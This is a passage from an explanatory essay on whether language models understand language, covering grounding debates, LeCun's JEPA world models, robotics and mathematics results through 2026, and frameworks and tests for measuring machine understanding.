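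Some philosophers agree that meaning depends on things outside language but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the examples of the mathematician Peano and the Andromeda galaxy. Most people who use these names have never seen the man or the galaxy, but they still refer to them because other people in their community established the names. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from the same community through its writings. A model's words would then refer to things such as coconuts, but this wouldn't help the model find them.

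### How language researchers divided

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the respondents, 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no.

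The survey's percentages cover only the 327 respondents who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, less a few who took no side, although Mitchell and Krakauer give the split as a share of all 480 people who completed the survey. Those 327 were about 5 per cent of the researchers who qualified. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample, well above their share of the field's professional association. In the United States, 61 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement, against 31 per cent in Europe, so a sample with more Europeans would probably have leaned towards disagreeing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word means.

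When the question was about a model also trained on images and other sensory data, agreement rose to 67 per cent. Assuming that nearly everyone who said yes for text also said yes for the richer data, about half of the researchers thought text could be enough, a third thought neither kind of training would be enough, and only about one in six thought the obstacle was the lack of other data. The survey ended five months before ChatGPT came out, and opinions may have shifted a good deal since.

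### The case for learning from video and action

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the most prominent engineer to hold that text is not enough. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs. In a 2022 essay that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a machine trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe".

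His case rests partly on how little of what people know ever gets into writing. Nobody writes down that a cup pushed off a table falls, or how a towel hangs when somebody picks it up by one corner, because every reader has seen it. Babies learn such things in their first months by watching and by handling objects. LeCun has compared the quantities of data in his talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

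16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model when he made the comparison, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text.

The comparison shows that sight delivers a lot of data, but not that understanding requires it. Most of what the eye receives in one second repeats what it received the second before. LeCun regards this repetition as an advantage because it gives a learner regularities to find. People blind from birth understand the world well with far less data. But they can touch and move, so their case is stronger evidence against the argument from data volume than against his wider claim that a learner has to act.

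The rest of LeCun's case is about planning. A machine has to predict what each possible action would lead to in order to choose well between them. He calls the part that makes these predictions a world model, a term that usually means an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes. He thinks training a machine to predict the next word is a poor way to give it one.

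### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

One way to train a network on video is to hide part of each clip and have the network fill in the missing pixels. LeCun thinks this wastes most of the network's capacity. If a clip shows a cup sliding towards the edge of a table in front of a window, the network has to predict how the cup will fall and also how every leaf outside will flutter, which nobody could predict. Where several outcomes are possible, a network penalized for each wrong pixel often does best by producing a blurred average of them.

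The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), avoids predicting pixels. A typical training step on video runs as follows:

1. Software divides a clip into a visible part *x* and a hidden part *y*. For example, *x* might show the cup sliding and *y* what happens next.
2. A network called an encoder turns *x* into a representation *s*ₓ, a set of numbers that summarises it.
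3. A second encoder turns *y* into a representation *s*ᵧ in the same way.
4. Another network, the predictor, receives *s*ₓ and some extra information *z*, such as where the hidden part lies or what action a robot has just taken. It produces a guess *ŝ*ᵧ at the representation of the hidden part.
5. The training procedure measures the distance ‖*ŝ*ᵧ − *s*ᵧ‖ and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make it smaller.

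Because the comparison is between representations, the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the cup. But they could also leave out everything and give the same numbers for every clip, in which case the prediction would always be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. Many versions prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first and never adjusting it directly to reduce the error. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, prevents it with a penalty that keeps the representations of different inputs spread out.

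In early 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested whether a video version, V-JEPA, had learned any elementary physics. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, an object might disappear behind a screen and not be there when the screen drops. The researchers measured how far each clip departed from the network's predictions. On one set of pairs, the impossible clip departed further 98 per cent of the time, while systems that predicted pixels and language models that could take video did little better than chance at telling the clips apart. This is good evidence for predicting representations, at least on simple scenes. Later that year a team at Meta published IntPhys 2, a harder set with busier scenes. People got nearly all of it right, but the video models did about as well as guessing.

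V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, added the ability to predict the effects of actions. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then trained a predictor on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts where many possible series of movements would lead, and picks the series that ends closest to the goal. The arm makes the first movement and the system plans again. Despite this very limited robot experience, in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. The researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, and each movement took about 16 seconds to plan.

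LeWorldModel, which LeCun and others published in March 2026, showed that a small JEPA can learn directly from pixels without most of the usual safeguards against collapse. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip in a few hours, but it was tested only on simple simulated tasks. None of these systems processes text, so to answer questions about videos, the V-JEPA 2 team connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model.

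### Spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet picture collection, makes a related case for what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive space, reason about it and act in it. Her essay *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025) describes language models as wordsmiths in the dark, knowledgeable but without experience. Her examples of spatial thinking include a driver picturing the gap between bumper and kerb, and Watson and Crick working out the structure of DNA by building physical models and moving the pieces until they fitted. She wants world models that can generate scenes with consistent geometry and physics, take in many kinds of input, and predict how an action will change a scene. Marble, the first product of her company World Labs, turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene that a user can move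 around in. This shows that Marble can generate scenes, but it is weaker evidence that Marble understands them.

Work from her academic collaborators gives more direct evidence. *Thinking in Space*, a 2025 conference paper, tested people and models on more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture were or which way to turn to reach a door. People got 79 per cent right and the best model of the time about 45. Models estimated distances better when they first laid out a map of the room. *Cambrian-S*, a November 2025 paper that Li and LeCun co-wrote with others, trained a language model with video input on some 590,000 spatial questions and raised its score on the same test by about 30 percentage points. The model still did badly when it had to remember unusual objects or keep count across hours of video. It improved when the team added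 a part that predicted the representation of the next frame and flagged frames that didn't match, which is close to LeCun's idea.

The large gain from extra questions is some evidence against the more radical version of the view, because it came from an ordinary kind of model with better-chosen data. The failure on long videos gives LeCun more support, although models that worked with text also had trouble remembering hours of material.

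### What counts as a world model

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who co-wrote the survey of the debate with Krakauer, points out in her 2025 essays on language models and world models that researchers have no agreed definition of "world model". LeCun means a model that predicts abstract representations and deliberately leaves out detail, whereas Li means one that can generate a detailed scene. By his standards, Marble generates detail that a world model should leave out. Other researchers use the term for any information about a situation that they can find inside a network, and by that definition a great many language models already have one. A network trained on New York taxi routes gave good directions even though the street map implied by its answers was badly wrong, so whether it had a world model depends on the definition.

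Mitchell's objection counts against the slogan that language models fail because they lack a world model. To make that claim testable, its proponents need to specify which part of the world the model should represent, how accurately, and for what use. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments, which report what particular systems can do.

### Models that are no longer text-only

The leading models now train on images and often sound as well as text. Bender and Koller's argument as stated doesn't apply to them, because its first premise describes a system that has seen only text. Some critics have concluded that the problem is on its way to being solved, and others that images were never what was missing. LeCun mostly takes the second view, because these models still turn images into tokens and learn from them much as they learn from words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further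 and argues that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world.

The more serious difficulty for the engineering case is that general-purpose language models have become good at controlling robots. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google researchers in 2022 could use a language model only to plan. It could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with finding a rag, but other software had to move the arm. A year later they took a language model that also accepted images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, and it began to output movements directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could specify gripper positions itself and was for a time the top-rated system on one robot benchmark, ahead of models built to control robots. By late November, language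 models held the first two places on an index covering several such benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, pouring water through a coffee filter and loading a washing machine. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43.

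Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal each time. But Artificial Analysis counted only five dishes placed in the rack in 90 attempts across all the models, and no model finished with a single piece of laundry in the machine. Somebody who had read LeCun in 2022 could have guessed which tasks would go badly, because people write at length about chess and arithmetic but hardly ever describe in words how to gather up a shirt.

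The humanoid test cannot show that text is enough, because the winning model isn't text-only. Its predecessor accepted pictures as well as text, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, and the test depends on a camera. The scores also depend on the software between the model and the robot. In Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. The humanoid test is still evidence against the expectation that a language model would be useless with a body unless it had a different architecture.

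Speed is still a large practical problem. GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. "Currently it's not very useful", Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams, though he added that its abilities had shocked people. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that such models would take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes and are too big to run on the robot itself. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

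Tests on real robots suggest that the weakness with soft objects may not last. The robotics company XDOF runs 16 tasks on a two-armed robot and repeats each one 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate at 41.2 per cent, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

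## The view that learning to predict produces understanding

Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton think that learning to predict text is a good way to learn what the text is about. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when ChatGPT came out. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. They argue that nobody can predict text very well without a model of what it describes, so a procedure that keeps improving a network's predictions will eventually produce understanding. On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't help with the bear because it had read too little.

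### How prediction could lead to understanding

Hinton said that to predict the next word really well, "you have to understand what's being said" (quoted in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, 2023). He was answering people who dismiss chatbots as "glorified autocomplete", a grander version of the phone feature that suggests the next word. Simple autocomplete can work from a table of which words often follow which. That is enough to suggest "you" after "thank", but not to complete "318 plus 467 is" correctly, unless that sum was in the text used to build the table. A network that gets such sums right in general must have some way of adding.

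Sutskever made the same case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that this is statistics, but he thought a network could compress the statistics only by working out what in the world produces them. People's writing comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network could learn about those from it.

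Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever thought that a good enough network could extrapolate from ordinary people to how someone with far greater insight would answer, even if no such person exists. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument, because pretraining compares predictions only with text that somebody wrote, so it can't correct a network's guess about what an imaginary genius would say.

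*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a clearer example. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript records the answer but not the thinking. To predict the answer, a network has to model, at least roughly, how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor will apply that knowledge. The example supports the view only when the answer is new, because a network can learn to repeat an answer that is in every textbook.

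A common objection is that such a simple training goal can produce only simple processing. The ethicist David Leslie concluded that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely they are to occur together. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution selects for things as simple as survival and reproduction, yet animals that evolved this way defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple goal can have complicated results, but researchers have to examine the inside of a particular network to find out whether it has had them there.

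The statistician who wrote the post about Hinton's remark has a different objection. He writes that he spends much of his time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete" in the style of a well-trained chatbot. If an expert can often give a useful reply out of habit, predicting such replies may require less understanding than Hinton supposes, at least in familiar conversations.

Hinton also believes that language models understand language in much the same way as people. He told R&D World that he introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that large ones are now the best model of how people understand language. The argument from prediction doesn't depend on this similarity, because a network could have a good model of what a text describes even if it learned very differently from a child, who learns her first words among people and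 objects and from far less language.

### What solving the murder is worth

Sutskever's best-known example, which he gave in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and announces that the murderer is, and the next word is a name. A reader who has followed the clues can predict the name. How strongly training rewards a network for doing so depends on the training loss, the quantity that pretraining tries to reduce:

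L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the network gave the actual next word, based on everything before it. (Real models predict tokens, but words make the example easier to follow.) A word counts as one bit if the network gave it a probability of one half, two bits if the probability was one quarter, and zero bits if the network was certain of it. The loss is the average number of bits per word.

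If the novel has eight suspects, the cost at the murderer's name depends on what the reader believes by then:

| Reader's belief | Probability given to the culprit | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All eight suspects are equally likely | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| Four are innocent and the other four equally likely | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| The culprit did it, with 90% confidence | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| An innocent suspect did it, with 90% confidence, and the other seven are equally likely | 1/70 | 6.13 |

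A reader who has solved the murder has a prediction loss about 2.85 bits lower than one who has followed nothing. Confident guessing doesn't help, because a wrong guess adds so much to the loss. A reader who always puts 90 per cent on one suspect has to be right about 52 per cent of the time to match the average loss of a reader who gives all eight suspects equal probability.

Training therefore does push the network towards identifying the murderer. At each word, it raises the network's score for the right answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that answer. If the network has used none of the clues and gives the murderer's name a probability of 0.125, the push is 0.875. If it gives the name a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1.

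But the murderer's name is one word among perhaps 100,000. Spread over the whole novel, the gain from solving the murder is

2.85 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.0000285 bits per word

Much shallower knowledge saves far more bits. Suppose the word "said" follows a line of dialogue 2,000 times in the novel, and the network learns to give it a probability of 50 per cent in those places instead of 25 per cent, which it can do without knowing who was killed. That saves one bit each time, or 2,000 bits in all, about 700 times as many as solving the murder.

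Shortcuts can also help a network predict the murderer's name. It might learn from other detective novels that the most obvious suspect is seldom guilty, and rule out half the cast without checking any alibis. That would remove one of the 2.85 bits. If the novel is famous, the network's training data may include a review that names the murderer, and the network could then predict the name with near certainty without having followed the plot.

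Sutskever's side can reasonably reply that keeping track of who was where, and who knew what, also helps to predict court reports, histories and family letters, so the small gains add up over a huge body of text. Once a network has learned the easy patterns, a larger share of its remaining errors comes from things it can't predict without following the content. Understanding should therefore come late in training, and first on subjects where it helps to predict many texts. This argument doesn't show how much any actual network understands.

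Sutskever has since become less satisfied with the results. In a later interview with Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they learn to new situations. His earlier argument was about prediction that is good enough, so this doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that a network can become very good at predicting without having learned everything about what produced the text.

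### The San Diego argument

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that machines have already reached general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They based their case on what language models can do and did not rely on the argument from prediction. But if they are right, a system that began by learning to predict text has acquired abilities that critics thought it never could.

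They define general intelligence as strong performance in each of many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the university, they do not require a machine to be perfect, master every task, work as a brain does, or surpass people. They look for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another. The first level is holding an adequate conversation. The second is winning gold medals at academic olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and showing competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which a machine doesn't need to do, since hardly any person does. They held that the best models had reached the first two levels. In a separate Turing test at San Diego in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time,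 more often than they took the actual humans for human.

Some of their replies to objections are stronger than others. They answer the complaint that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories too. When responding to the objection that models have no body, they say that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a poor example, since he could see and hear, and had walked and handled things for about twenty years before he fell ill.

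The most important objection to the view that learning to predict produces understanding is that language models are "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others coined the phrase in 2021 for systems that recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. Such a system should fail on problems that are really new. Chen and colleagues answer that current models solve unpublished mathematics problems, and that training on computer code improves their reasoning about other subjects. They add that people also have to extract structure from correlations, so the question is how deep the extraction goes. They call a theory dogma if its defenders respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder.

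That is a fair answer to anyone who said that language models can't solve new problems. It is a weaker answer to someone who says that the new problems resemble old ones closely enough for recombination to work. To make that claim testable, critics would have to specify in advance how new a problem must be for recombination to fail.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the commentary confuses high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. In the abstract of their paper *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, they accept that models have solved some open problems in mathematics but deny that this establishes general intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego four, conceded to Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand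 why we were successful".

### The open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the charge that language models only parrot their training data, because there is no published solution to copy. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

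Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the number at 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, while Williams (2026) put it at 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

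The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, was apparently proved on 20 November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected on that assumption by not much more than the square root of n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

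Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already stated the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself.

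Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. A computer can efficiently calculate the determinant of a table of numbers, which is a sum with plus and minus signs. The conjecture is roughly that no efficient method exists for calculating the permanent, which is the same sum with only plus signs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower limits on the number of steps needed, so the two systems probably did not find the same argument.

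### What the proofs show about understanding mathematics

These results are strong evidence that language models can draw inferences from the mathematics they have learned and use it in new ways. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so its 17 million lines had to spell out every step of whatever it used from those 50 years that Mathlib lacked.

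The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and unstated assumptions, which readers fill in from what they already know. A system that learned number theory from such papers and turned it into working Lean has done much of what Bar-Hillel thought only an intelligent reader could do. Models also seem able to read new mathematics. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

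Some of the understanding behind the Riemann proof was Alpöge's own. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that the AI could have done it alone. In his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But human guidance can't account for the October results in the same way, since most of them came from a single prompt.

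Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and led to little else. The comparison is only partly fair, because Deep Blue chose from a few dozen legal moves at a time, while someone trying to prove a theorem can introduce any definition or intermediate result. Without a good idea of which ones might help, even a very fast computer would make no progress.

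The evidence is weaker for explanation. Alpöge published no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the key claims in a reasonable form, it put them together from statements scattered across the paper. De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI proofs have not done so. Their complaint about what mathematicians have gained is serious, but a system can understand something and still explain it badly.

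The proofs also depend on more than prediction. After pretraining, developers train current models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Keller and Eisenmann mention AlphaProof, a 2024 system that learned formal mathematics by reinforcement learning and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

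Trial and error can reward understanding far more strongly than prediction does. A network that predicts every word of the detective novel except the murderer's name loses only three bits over 100,000 words. If a network writes a long proof in Lean with one false step, the checker rejects the whole proof, and the network gets no credit for the correct lines. But a network without mathematical knowledge would hardly ever produce a valid proof to learn from. Pretraining supplies that knowledge, which partly supports Sutskever and Hinton's view.

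### From theorems to ordinary texts

Mathematics is unusual because a program can check the work. Aaronson noted on the day of the Riemann announcement that nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had been wrong. Contracts, medical histories and novels have no equivalent of Lean. Marcus argues that methods that depend on checking will therefore help much less in other fields, and quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that proving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Williams thinks models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

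Yudkowsky finds the proof alarming, but he nearly agrees with Marcus about which kinds of tasks the methods suit. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much that covers. Yudkowsky's main worry is that it includes improving AI itself.

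A theorem also needs much less contextualising than most texts. Once proved, it stays true no matter who wrote the proof or why. A model could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still fail to identify when a notice about a closed bridge is out of date.

The detective novel is one of the few ordinary texts with an answer that an examiner can mark. The examiner could give a model twenty unpublished novels with eight suspects each, cut off each novel before the murderer is named, and ask who did it and which clues prove it. Guessing would identify the murderer in two or three of them on average. If the examiner then changed one alibi so that a different suspect must be guilty, a model that had followed the plot would change its answer, but one that relied on the habits of detective writers probably would not.

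## The view that understanding comes in degrees, and what comprehension tests show

Some researchers think that whether a machine understands depends on the purpose, and that the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the debate ends close to this position, suggesting that AI has produced new modes of understanding that belong with the human one in a "larger zoo of related concepts". People understand a subject by compressing it into a few causes, as astronomers did when they replaced Ptolemy's epicycles with Newton's gravity. Language models exploit correlations on a scale that no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer expect the statistical kind of understanding to do better where there is a lot of data to learn from, and the human kind to do better where data is scarce but the causes are clear.

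The contrast between getting the right answer and understanding it also arises with people. Critics of quantum mechanics have long complained that it lets physicists calculate the right answer without understanding why it is right. With a language model, though, someone first has to find out whether it understands or only produces right answers.

### Three kinds of understanding in one network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for the answer in what researchers have found inside networks. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds:

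- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. A model has it if the same internal pattern responds to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, to a description of the bridge in another language, and to a photograph.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things by facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and can keep up when the facts change.
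- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that produces them all.

A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 is an unusually clear case of principled understanding. Its only task was addition on a dial with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 126 comes round to 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues analysed the network and found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles, so that any total past the end of the dial came round to the right place. On a single dial, the correct answer 13 scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 14 score cos(360°/113) ≈ 0.998. The network combined five dials that turned at different speeds, so that only 13 scored well on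 all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side with little central control. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate that the sum was near 92 with a separate calculation that it ended in 5. Other mechanisms, including memory of the training text, are much cruder and can override the better ones. Researchers have found circuits that follow the logic of a syllogism correctly, yet the models that contain them are less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is implausible, such as "some apples are institutions".

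If this is right, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model understood even a single question, because memory, a shortcut and a real rule may all have contributed to its reply. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model can understand some things in a real sense and still deserve less trust than a person who gives the same answers.

### Understanding as performance

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, think a system's internal workings are irrelevant to whether it understands. They follow the pragmatist philosophers, who held that a concept means no more than its practical consequences. If all of a system's answers suggest that it understands, they see nothing further to look for.

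They also point out that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. So their definition starts from a domain, which has four parts: a set of questions *Q*, a probability distribution Δ that sets how often each question comes up, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a scoring rule *S* that gives each answer a mark from 0 to 1. They call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the domain if its answers, *ans*(*q*), meet two conditions:

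average of *S*(*q*, *ans*(*q*)) ≥ PG

probability that *S*(*q*, *ans*(*q*)) = 0 is at most RID

Here *q* is a question drawn according to Δ, PG is a passing grade such as 0.7, and RID is a very small number such as 0.0005. A history student who averages 0.9 but claims in one answer out of fifty that Napoleon went to Vietnam meets the first condition and fails the second. "I don't know" is a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1, but it may be the best answer to an open question.

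This definition includes a threshold, which the examiner chooses. Arithmetic for a sixteen-year-old and arithmetic for a professional mathematician are different domains, and the passing grade can be lower for a system that drafts birthday cards than for one that reads X-rays. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged in 2024 that language models understood only very narrow domains, such as the capital cities of countries. The models have changed a great deal since then, so that judgment is now more dated than the method.

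### How many questions it takes

The only way to be certain that a system meets the definition is to ask it every question in the domain, and any domain worth testing has far too many. The examiner can instead draw questions at random and work out how likely the result would be if the system were worse than it looks. Suppose it gets 1 per cent of all the questions wrong. The probability that it answers *n* random questions without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when

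*n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

An examiner who asks 299 random questions and gets 299 right answers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If one answer is wrong, the examiner needs 473 questions to reach the same confidence. A perfect score on 100 questions shows, with the same confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent.

Ruling out ridiculous answers takes many more questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting RID so that a system has a 95 per cent chance of answering a hundred questions without saying anything ridiculous, which allows about one ridiculous answer in 2,000. Confirming a rate that low takes nearly 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers, and their rule of thumb is 10,000. Marking 10,000 answers at ten dollars each costs $100,000, and the examiner has to pay that again whenever the developer retrains the model.

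Explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose half the questions in a domain are multiplications, and the system outputs the program it uses to multiply. The examiner can check the program once and stop asking about multiplication. An overall error rate of 1 per cent then allows a rate of 2 per cent on the other half, and since 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049, 149 questions are enough. A good explanation replaces many answers because it shows how the system would handle questions that nobody asked.

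The saving depends on the system having used the procedure it gives, and using the same one every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that both assumptions are optimistic. A program that the system runs comes close to satisfying them, but a paragraph of plausible reasoning may not. The syllogism about apples shows that a model can contain a sound procedure and still not follow it.

The arithmetic also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Beckmann and Queloz's worry about shortcuts is relevant here, because a shortcut can work on every question of the kinds sampled and fail on other kinds. Most published tests support even weaker conclusions, since their questions are not a random sample from any particular set.

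### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of intelligence than Alan Turing's imitation game. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its later history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each item in the challenge is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. Readers can tell whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase because they know how objects fit into containers.

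The plan was to take one sentence from each pair at random and ask what its pronoun referred to. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it does no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve from word associations. For example, he would not allow a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

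At a Winograd schema competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent with a pretrained language model in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1 per cent that November. The test's creators had more or less assumed that people would score close to 100 per cent.

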